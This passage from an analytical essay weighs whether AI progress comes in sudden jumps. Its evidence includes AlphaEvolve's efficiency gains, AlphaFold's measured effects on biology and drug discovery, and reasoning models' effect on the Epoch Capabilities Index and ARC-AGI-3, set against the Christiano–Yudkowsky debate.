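- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.
- A matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini, Google's language model, became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
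- A version of FlashAttention, a standard routine for running transformers, became 32% faster in one configuration.
- AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary parts from a TPU circuit, though Google's chip design software found the same saving independently.

These are Google's own figures, but the company has put the scheduling rule and the Gemini routine into use. At Google's size, 0.7% is a lot of machines, but it is a small change in efficiency. At the pace of improvement that OpenAI found in image recognition, the compute needed for training falls by 1% in about a week.

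Gemini helped to speed up its own training, which is a simple form of the self-improvement that Yudkowsky described in 2008. A 1% speedup is far too small to start a chain reaction unless later rounds produce much larger gains. But finding the faster routine took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineers' work, and that saving may matter more than the speedup itself.

Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now describes the system for outside customers, who must still supply working code and a way to score it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it.

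### Mathematical records and simple baselines

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics where the aim is to find an object that scores better than any known one. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Most of the improvements that Novikov and colleagues highlight are under 1%. For example, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one; the previous record was 592. It also lowered the best upper bound on a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

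The mathematician Terence Tao suggested some of these problems and later took part in a larger trial on 67 problems, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) point out in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that, in this trial, a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem could decide whether AlphaEvolve found a better result or got stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) likewise reports that experts spent many months working out the goals and constraints that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

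DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, so outsiders have built several open versions. One, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search is necessary. They compared methods on nine of its mathematical problems, allowing each method $20 of language model use per problem. Their simplest method generates many programs independently with the model and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and prompts it for another batch. Neither deliberately builds on the best programs found so far.

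The batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, on six of the nine problems. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably at much lower cost. But the batch method used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than AlphaEvolve's models, so a better language model may have made up for its simpler search.

It also found only 438 spheres in the 11-dimensional problem, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. This helps explain an apparent conflict with DeepMind's ablations, in which removing evolution clearly hurt performance. DeepMind ran those tests on the sphere problem and on matrix multiplication, which Gideoni and colleagues did not include. Evolution may help mainly on difficult problems.

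Rewriting a problem from Fourier analysis improved the result more than changing the search method did. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better), and all of Gideoni and colleagues' methods also reached 0.3521. The researchers, rather than a search program, then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions. Every method they tested then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

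### Why the gains were smaller than in Go and proteins

| Task | Earlier best | New result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor: 4×4 matrices modulo 2 | 49 multiplications | 47 | −4% |
| AlphaTensor: 4×5 by 5×5 matrices | 80 multiplications | 76 | −5% |
| AlphaDev: sorting five numbers | 46 instructions | 42 | −9% |
| AlphaEvolve: 4×4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 | −2% |
| AlphaEvolve: spheres in 11 dimensions | 592 spheres | 593 | +0.2% |

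AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity doesn't work well here. The record for multiplying 4×4 matrices had not changed since 1969, so the earlier rate of progress was zero. Any improvement therefore counts as infinitely many years of progress at that rate, even one as small as saving one or two multiplications.

These percentages can't be compared directly with Elo or GDT_TS points either. A fairer test is whether older methods could match the new systems. No Go program without neural networks came close to AlphaGo, and no hand-built protein program came close to AlphaFold 2. In algorithm discovery, however, a search using flips beat AlphaTensor's result for 5×5 matrices within two months, and random changes to a good program matched AlphaDev's results on the fixed-length sorts.

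One likely reason is that sorting left less room for improvement. Sorting three numbers takes at least 17 of AlphaDev's instructions, so one instruction was the most anyone could save. Mathematicians don't know how much room is left in matrix multiplication, because they haven't established the smallest number of multiplications even for 3×3 matrices. A perfect verifier can confirm that an answer is correct without showing whether a much better one exists.

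AlphaGo's strength lay in its networks, which had to evaluate new positions in every game, so a rival needed networks of its own to compete. A matrix multiplication method, by contrast, is a finished result that anyone can copy, check and use as the start of another search. Even a much better way of searching therefore gives its owner only a brief lead.

Self-play probably also helped in Go, because the opponent improves along with the system and every game has a winner. In the algorithm games, one wrong instruction can make a whole program fail, so an untrained system gets much less useful feedback. DeepMind had to create training exercises for AlphaTensor to get around this.

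AlphaDev's largest gain came outside these famous problems, on a routine for reading numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. Its version was about three times as fast as the human one. Programmers have probably studied that routine far less than short sorts, and Christiano would expect larger gains on problems fewer people have worked on. But one routine is weak evidence, and Google already had reason to make it fast.

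## What AlphaFold has changed in biology and drug discovery

A protein's shape is usually just one input to a longer project, so a large gain in predicting it may have a much smaller effect on biology, and a smaller one still on medicine. AlphaFold 2 raised the best CASP scores on the hardest proteins by about 25 points in two years. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped to assess it, said it would change medicine, research and bioengineering, and added, "It will change everything." Economists have since measured some of its effects.

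### Who uses it

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and, with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, put 365,000 predicted structures online, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the free database covered more than 200 million proteins. Experimenters had solved the structures of about 130,000 different proteins since the 1970s, often at a cost of $100,000 or more each, according to the economists Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). At that price, 200 million structures would have cost $20 trillion, but nobody wanted most of them enough to pay that much. In 2026 DeepMind and its partners added almost two million predicted complexes, in which proteins bind to one another, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

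Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, count nearly 41,000 papers that cite at least one of three main AlphaFold 2 papers, and estimate that 63,000 researchers have used AlphaFold 2 in their methods. These numbers are large for a scientific tool, but protein science is a large field. Hill and Stein studied a curated collection of protein papers, and only about 2% of those published in 2024 cited AlphaFold. Some of the rest probably used it without citing it.

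### Measuring the effect on research

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology and with researchers who took up other leading methods of the same period. They matched researchers on their earlier careers. AlphaFold 2's users submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the baseline but published only 2.5% more papers. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold 2 as an ordinary one, but the researchers who used the program had no significant rise in clinical citations.

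AlphaFold 2 may not have caused the differences, since productive, well-funded researchers may have been quicker to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't establish strict causal links. The Innovation Growth Lab also acknowledges support from Google DeepMind (formerly DeepMind). In its summary of the study, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that users see an increase of over 40% in "novel" experimental structures, but the 45% to 49% figure covers all structures.

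Hill and Stein made a better comparison, between proteins that already had an experimental structure when the predictions came out and proteins that didn't. The first group made up about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database. The predictions added little to what biologists knew about that group but a great deal to what they knew about the second, so if AlphaFold 2 mattered, research on the second group should have grown faster after 2021. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. Afterwards, research on the second group grew by 16% to 25% relative to the first on average, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures, so these figures measure research on what the proteins do.

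The result is measured relative to proteins that already had structures, so part of it could come from biologists moving away from those proteins, which had each attracted at least nine times as many papers as the others. A 20% rise for all the others would add roughly a tenth to the total if research on proteins with structures continued as it would have anyway, but nothing if biologists only switched proteins.

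Hill and Stein give the example of the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold helped her group to identify a little-studied sperm protein, Tmem81, and to guess that it and two others formed a complex that bound to Bouncer. The group still had to test this by hand, and its experiments confirmed the guess.

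AlphaFold has not replaced experimental work on protein structures, but it has changed how crystallographers do that work. Hill and Stein found that laboratories deposited new structures at nearly the same rate after 2021 as before. X-ray measurements alone don't determine a structure, so crystallographers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data. When no similar protein had a known structure, they used to need slower methods. By early 2024, among crystallographers who used a starting model but had no similar known structure, more than half took the model from AlphaFold.

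Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, used AlphaFold 2's confidence scores to test whether experiments increased more on proteins that the program predicts with high confidence. For a protein with confident predictions along its whole length, deposits of experimental structures rose by 41%. Nearly all of the increase seems to have come from further work on proteins that already had a structure, where deposits rose by 64%, while deposits of first structures did not increase. Laboratories produced more structures of proteins in alternative shapes or bound to other molecules, and fewer with entirely new folds.

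The 41% rise and Hill and Stein's flat total can both be right. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another in the same years, so they would find a rise even if laboratories had only moved their experiments from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones.

The studies also disagree about novelty. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson link AlphaFold 2 to more unusual structures, whereas Mohnen and Gans find fewer new folds. The second result is probably more reliable, because researchers who already planned to study unusual proteins had the most reason to use AlphaFold. It assumes, however, that well-predicted proteins would not have drawn more experiments even without AlphaFold. If that assumption holds, the archive used to train AlphaFold 2 is now growing more slowly in the areas where new examples would most help its successors.

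All these effects are much smaller than the gain in prediction. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) suggests that AlphaFold produced new concepts mainly within a small community of computational biologists. Elsewhere, it revived questions that researchers had nearly abandoned because they couldn't get the protein structures they needed.

### What a predicted structure leaves out

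AlphaFold 2 normally predicts one shape per sequence, but many proteins move as they work, and some have two quite different stable folds. *Classifying Metamorphic versus Single-Fold Proteins with Statistical Learning and AlphaFold2* (2025) reports that the program by default predicts only one of those two folds. The program also doesn't account for conditions such as acidity or a bound drug, which can change a protein's shape. ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026) describes a way to reduce both problems by guiding the program with laboratory data.

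AlphaFold 2 has difficulty predicting the effects of mutations for a related reason. Changing one amino acid in a protein hardly changes the alignment of related sequences, so AlphaFold 2 often predicts almost the same structure, even if the real protein would no longer fold.

Nor does the shape of a protein show how strongly a drug will bind to it. Chemists measure this by the dissociation constant $K_d$, the concentration of drug at which half of the protein molecules have one attached. It is related to the energy of binding by

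$$\Delta G = RT \ln K_d$$

where $RT$ is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. A tenfold change in $K_d$ therefore corresponds to 0.59 × 2.3, or about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, roughly what one weak hydrogen bond contributes. A model can place every atom nearly correctly and still leave the strength of binding uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

Even AlphaFold's confident predictions contain errors. Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones. According to Hill and Stein, about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. If ten amino acids line the pocket where a drug binds, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right about 35% of the time. Errors probably cluster, which would leave more pockets entirely correct. Berkeley Lab, some of whose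 scientists took part in the study, describes the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses that still need experimental confirmation.

It is less clear how much such errors matter for finding drugs. Chemists use docking programs to fit large numbers of molecules into a protein's pocket and pick the most promising ones to test. Predicted structures have often done poorly in retrospective tests, which check whether docking would have picked out known drugs. Jiankun Lyu and colleagues (2024) ran a prospective trial instead. They docked large libraries of molecules against AlphaFold 2's models of two receptors, made and tested the best candidates, and compared them with candidates chosen using experimental structures. Similar proportions of both sets bound to the receptors.

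The difference may arise partly because retrospective tests favour experimental structures. A protein often changes shape slightly to hold a drug, and many experimental structures capture the protein with a known drug already in its pocket. That pocket suits the drug and its close relatives. A slightly different pocket may suit other molecules equally well, but only a prospective trial can reveal this. The prospective trial is therefore the better guide to finding new drugs, although it covered only two receptors.

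### From a target to an approved drug

Hill and Stein divide drug development into four steps. Biologists first establish that a protein plays a part in a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that binds to it and improve that molecule. Next come tests in animals, to see how the body handles the drug and whether it is toxic, and finally trials in people. The whole process typically takes 10 to 15 years. The table uses round numbers that fit this range, with a success rate for trials close to the usual industry estimate of about one in ten:

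| Step | Years | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the target matters in the disease | 2 | 60% |
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4 | 50% |
| Tests in animals | 1 | 70% |
| Trials in people and approval | 7 | 10% |
| Whole process | 14 | 2% |

If a step takes a fraction $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the total time $T$ falls to

$$T' = T\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{s}\right)$$

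Suppose chemists used to spend one of their four years waiting for a structure, and now get it in minutes. Then $f$ is 1/14 and $s$ is so large that the last term is negligible, so the process takes 13 years instead of 14. If AI made the entire second step instantaneous, the process would still take ten years.

Failures matter more than delays, especially failures in trials. If every search for a molecule succeeded, twice as many candidates would reach animal tests, but a company would still have to put ten drugs through trials for each one approved. Raising the success rate of trials from 10% to 20% would cut that number to five. Many drugs fail in trials because acting on the target doesn't help patients enough, and researchers can't predict that from the target's structure.

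The development of HIV drugs shows that other parts of the process can be sped up too. Researchers solved the structure of one of the virus's enzymes in 1989, and chemists designed a drug, saquinavir, to block it. Regulators had created faster procedures for AIDS drugs, which allowed them to approve saquinavir in 1995, after about six years of development. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's remark that much of the delay in medicine is bureaucratic, although few diseases justify the same urgency.

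In their data on early drug research, Hill and Stein found no rise by the end of 2024 in tests of whether small molecules bind to the proteins with newly predicted structures. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies don't publish most of these tests. A shortage of possible targets is an unlikely explanation, since Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. They think it more likely that biologists still know too little about what the proteins with newly predicted structures do. The Innovation Growth Lab likewise calls AlphaFold 2's effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

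### AlphaFold 3 and the state of prediction in late 2026

In 2024 DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug company Hassabis founded within Google's parent company Alphabet in 2021, presented AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. DeepMind at first kept the trained model private and still restricts it to certain non-commercial uses. OpenFold, which AlQuraishi co-founded in 2021, releases its models to everyone. Drug companies help pay for its computing because they don't want to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

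In the 2024 contest, CASP16, predictors did not miss the fold of any individual domain. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room left to improve backbone predictions. Complexes were much harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Predictions of antibodies bound to their antigens were among the worst. Evolutionary information offers little help with these because the body makes a new antibody within weeks, so the two proteins have no long shared history in which their sequences could have changed together.

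CASP's organisers (2026) write that these results suggest a plateau. They chose CASP17's categories to cover areas where deep learning still does badly, including antibodies, drug-like molecules, RNA and proteins that take several shapes. They stopped accepting predictions in September 2026 and scheduled the results for the end of November.

People disagree about what is holding progress back. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost only about $80,000 at 2026 prices, so compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle. couteiral also doubts that data is the main obstacle, given how much money the leading companies have.

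A recent experiment suggests that training data matters a good deal, at least for drugs. Five pharmaceutical companies trained OpenFold3, the open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 private structures of proteins with molecules bound to them, without showing one another the structures. Inc. Russia reports that the new version was highly accurate in more than half of 1,056 test cases, compared with about a third for the original and about 40% for Boltz-2, another open model. Nobody has peer-reviewed the result yet, and outsiders can't freely test the model. But the architecture didn't change, so the gain must have come from the extra training.

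### Isomorphic Labs and its timetable

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, which the company says is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how drugs bind to unfamiliar proteins. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly the drugs bind. If the company's claims are true, this would fill one of the gaps described above. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, a company profile, notes that nobody has independently replicated the results.

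Isomorphic Labs has moved towards clinical trials more slowly than it promised. In 2025 Hassabis said the company would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026) gave the same date in May. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion of investment and said it was driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials", which suggests that no trials had begun.

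A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development and gives little evidence of whether the drugs will work. The company has now raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). This reflects investors' hopes. Christiano's guess that AlphaFold 2 was worth fairly little will be easier to judge once somebody has sold a drug that depended on it.

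Google seems less interested in the original project. In July 2026, Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the company had broken up the AlphaFold team and moved many of its members to Gemini or Isomorphic Labs. Jumper had left for Anthropic.

### Late effects and designed proteins

Optimists reply that it is too early to expect drugs from AlphaFold. The first predictions became public in July 2021, so a drug that began with one of them would normally reach patients between 2031 and 2036. Nobody should expect such a drug by 2026, whether AlphaFold turns out to matter a great deal or hardly at all.

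Earlier stages of research give the optimists some support. In Hill and Stein's comparison, papers on how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease did not increase at first but had risen by at least 60% in 2024, relative to proteins that already had structures. This research has to come before a search for drugs. If the optimists are right, tests of molecules on these proteins should start to increase within the next few years. If they don't, delay will not be a convincing explanation.

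Another reply is that designing new proteins will matter more than predicting the structures of natural ones. A designer starts with a task, such as binding to a virus, and looks for a sequence that will fold into a suitable shape. Structure prediction can rule out many bad sequences before anyone makes them in a laboratory. *Evolutionary constraints on protein fold diversity* (2026) describes a small designed protein with a fold not seen in nature. It carries three separate pieces of a respiratory virus and binds three different antibodies, which could be useful in a vaccine. No one yet knows how often such new folds will be useful. Predictors are also less reliable for them, because an invented protein has no relatives whose sequences can be aligned with its own.

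Design now has its own blind contests. In one, 29 organisations submitted 511 antibodies against part of the virus that causes COVID-19, and the organisers made and tested them. Aureka (2026), the company that won the main task, says that its best antibody bound about 2,000 times as tightly as the one it started from. By the formula above, that is a gain of about 4.5 kilocalories per mole. The task was favourable because researchers have studied this target extremely well and the organisers supplied laboratory data. Success on less familiar targets would be stronger evidence for the optimists, but it would mainly shorten the second step in the table, since designed antibodies have to pass the same animal tests and trials as any other drug.

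## Whether broad AI capability has jumped in the same way

AlphaGo could only play Go, and AlphaFold 2 only predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky expects that a new method could make a general system much better at many things at once. Such a gain should appear in a score that covers many kinds of task. Researchers had no such score in 2016, but they have a rough one now.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

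Language models usually reach the top of a new test within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, so a single test can't show a long trend. To get around this, Epoch AI combined nearly 40 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability $C$ and the test's difficulty $D$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

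Here $a$ is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult tests, and a test counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. This lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126.2. The record had risen to 130.0 by June 2024, a rate of about 3 points a year. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They scored 135.8 and 136.6. The higher score beat the old record by 6.6 points, and about 0.2 years had passed since that record, so by AI Impacts' method o1-mini was

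$$\frac{6.6}{3.0} - 0.2 \approx 2 \text{ years early}$$

Using o1-preview instead gives 1.7 years. Epoch's own estimates of the earlier rate are higher and make the step smaller:

| Earlier progress used as the baseline | Points a year | o1-mini's lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2 years |
| Line through all non-reasoning record-holders, 2023 to 2025 | 6 | 0.9 years |
| December 2021 to April 2024 | 8 | 0.6 years |

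The last rate comes from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which warns that its figures from before 2023 are very uncertain.

All three estimates are far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, but the first baseline covers only 15 months and depends on two models. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. For o1-mini to have been ten years early, GPT-4's true score would have to be about 129.2, near the top of that interval.

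GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 137.6 in February 2025. The older approach therefore reached o1-mini's level in less than six months, although the full version of o1 had scored 142.7 by then.

### A faster trend

What changed after o1 was the rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Continuing the non-reasoning line to that date gives about 144, so the field was some three years ahead of it. (On the slow baseline of 3 points a year, it was nearly nine years ahead.)

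This lead built up over 13 successive records. The largest gain after o1-mini was 6 points, with o1. If people keep improving a new method, it can evidently put a field years ahead of its old trend without any one release being much of a surprise.

It's less clear that reasoning models caused the whole change. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It assumes one sharp break, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. The size of the change also depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase as the step from 85 to 100.

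Another measure provides evidence that the acceleration is real. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take human experts and estimates the longest tasks a model can usually complete. Progress on this measure sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, including METR's and an index of mathematics tests.

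### What reasoning models share with AlphaZero

OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes a group of attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to

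$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Like AlphaZero, the model learns from its own attempts without a person judging them.

The training signal is cruder than AlphaZero's because it rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes, as AlphaGo's self-play training did in 2016. DeepSeek tried tree search, but found that text has far too many possible continuations and that it was hard to train a network to judge unfinished text.

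Reasoning models also lack an exact simulator for most of what people want from them. A computer can test a program by running it, but it can't work out how a patient will respond to a treatment or whether a business plan will succeed. Reasoning models also start from human text, which AlphaZero didn't need.

Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with its earlier V3 is close to an ablation, because both use the same base model. V3 scored 133.1 on the index and R1 scored 139.7, a gain equal to about a year's progress at the rate for non-reasoning models. By DeepSeek's figures, the computing for R1's extra training cost about $300,000, compared with over $5 million for V3. The comparison is good evidence that the method mattered, though part of the gain comes from inference compute, because R1 also writes much longer answers.

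R1 appeared only four months after o1-preview. Christiano would expect competitors to follow that quickly in a field with so much money in it.

### A jump on a single test

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a program into small games without telling it the rules or the aim. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

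The Epoch index showed no comparable jump. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, and the line it had fitted to records up to June gives 165.3 for that date.

Some of the contrast comes from how test scores work. In the index's formula, a score stays near zero while a model is well below a test's difficulty, then climbs steeply, so steady progress in $C$ can look like a sudden breakthrough. But this doesn't explain all of the contrast. Opus 4.6 and Astra are about 12 points apart on the index. On a test where scores take a year to climb from 10% to 90% at the current pace, a 12-point gain would raise a score of 0.5% to about 18%. If the climb takes two years, the same gain would raise the score to only 3%.

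So models improved faster at this kind of game than they did in general, probably partly because developers had put little work into such games before the test appeared. The software around the model also affects the score. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard set-up, which is the fairest for comparing companies. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's tools for managing what stays in the model's context.

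AI Impacts' method can't express this gain as a number of years of progress, because the test had no earlier trend. It's also a mistake to pick out the most dramatic test after the fact, since there are many tests and scores on some will rise suddenly even if general progress is steady. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that nobody looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 could have anticipated the rise in reading comprehension after 2016. By 2018 language models had passed human scores on one reading test, but they were still useless for most tasks.

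AI Impacts similarly argues that if AlphaZero is the only discontinuity among many areas, it gives little reason to expect one in any other particular area.

An average can hide a jump in one ability, which matters to anyone worried about a specific danger, such as a model that suddenly becomes good at breaking into computers. But Yudkowsky claims that one advance could raise many abilities together, in which case scores on most of the tests would rise at once, and so would the index. The index is therefore the better evidence on his claim, and so far its rise has sped up without a large step.

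### Trying to agree on a test

Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty with single tests when they argued over EfficientZero in November 2021. The program learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Its published scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best, depending on the average used. Yudkowsky thought this ratio meant little and asked how much more play the older programs would need to catch up. Christiano agreed that the amount of play was the right unit, and the writer Gwern Branwen used it in the fourfold estimate.

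Christiano replied that the benchmark was already improving quickly. He was relying on a guess that the two previous years had brought gains of about four and two times. The record for such short play had been held by a small academic group, and never by DeepMind's MuZero. The group's program learned to predict the game in more detail than MuZero did, but it didn't search. EfficientZero combined that kind of prediction with MuZero's search, and Christiano thought most researchers would have expected the combination to work.

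He said a large advance would have surprised him if DeepMind had put a similar effort into the same problem and failed. In that case, he would have given a new team only a 10% to 20% chance of making one. He would also have been surprised if the paper had turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work, since much larger teams were already trying to do that.

Christiano agreed that his view depended on transformative AI coming from a crowded field, and thought that learning Atari quickly was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI. Yudkowsky complained that this made the view hard to test, because every present-day example was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind. He added that if EfficientZero didn't count against Christiano's view, smooth progress on other unprofitable tests shouldn't count in its favour.

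That seems right, which makes reasoning models a better test than EfficientZero. They came from a leading company in a crowded, expensive field, and others soon matched their modest initial lead. This fits Christiano's view well. It would have fit less well if the method had come from a small group working on something else.

### Olympiad mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky did both estimate the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano recorded his estimate of 8% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky had said at least 16%.

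In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean defines exactly which steps are valid and when a proof is complete, just as the rules of Go define legal moves and wins. Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People had to translate the contest problems by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

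A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, without using Lean, within the students' time limit. The specialised system had led for only a year, whereas no general system caught up with AlphaGo nearly that quickly.

The forecasts favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is weak evidence, since both men thought a gold medal unlikely, but they had set the test in advance. Shortly before the 2025 results, MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, found that the best publicly available model scored only 13 points on the same problems, so the new models' 35 points surprised most people outside the companies.

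### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think general systems have not yet fully benefited from AlphaZero's approach. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up most of the high-quality human text and that a system trained to imitate people can't discover much that people don't already know. A system that learns from its own actions doesn't have this limit, and its data gets better as the system improves. AlphaProof, one of their main examples, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

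Silver and Sutton expect future systems to learn over months or years instead of in short exchanges. These systems would act in the world through computers or laboratory equipment and get their rewards from measured results. A health assistant, for instance, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. If this works for goals in general, learning from experience could advance AI in many fields as self-play did in Go.

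One objection is that experience is slow to gather outside a simulator. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day training run. If an agent needed that many results and each took a month to arrive, 10,000 copies working at once would need about 41 years. Silver and Sutton could answer that an agent that already knows a great deal needs far fewer examples. That is probably true, but nobody knows how many fewer.

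Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), points out how little a reasoning model learns from each attempt. A model that predicts text gets a correction at every word. A right-or-wrong result carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, where $p$ is the chance of success. That is 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time and 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, even if the attempt ran to tens of thousands of words. Longer tasks make this worse.

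In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but that the original models solved more problems when both had a great many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. AlphaZero's training clearly did more than that, since it began with random play. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a model for longer, and it solved problems that the original model never solved, so the limit may partly reflect short training runs.

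These objections explain why progress might be slow in fields without quick, automatic checks. They are less convincing for mathematics and programming, where attempts take few resources and the checks are good. Another jump seems most likely in those two fields, and it might not extend far beyond them.

### How much new methods depend on scale

Yudkowsky's scenario needs a new method that works far better on existing hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much past methods had helped at different scales. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small experiments and a survey of other work, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over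 the previous kind of network grows with the amount of compute.

This finding gives some support to both sides. A method whose advantage grows with scale could produce a large gain as soon as a company with enough chips adopts it. But a small group might hardly notice that advantage, which makes it less likely that someone working in a neglected area will build the decisive system alone.

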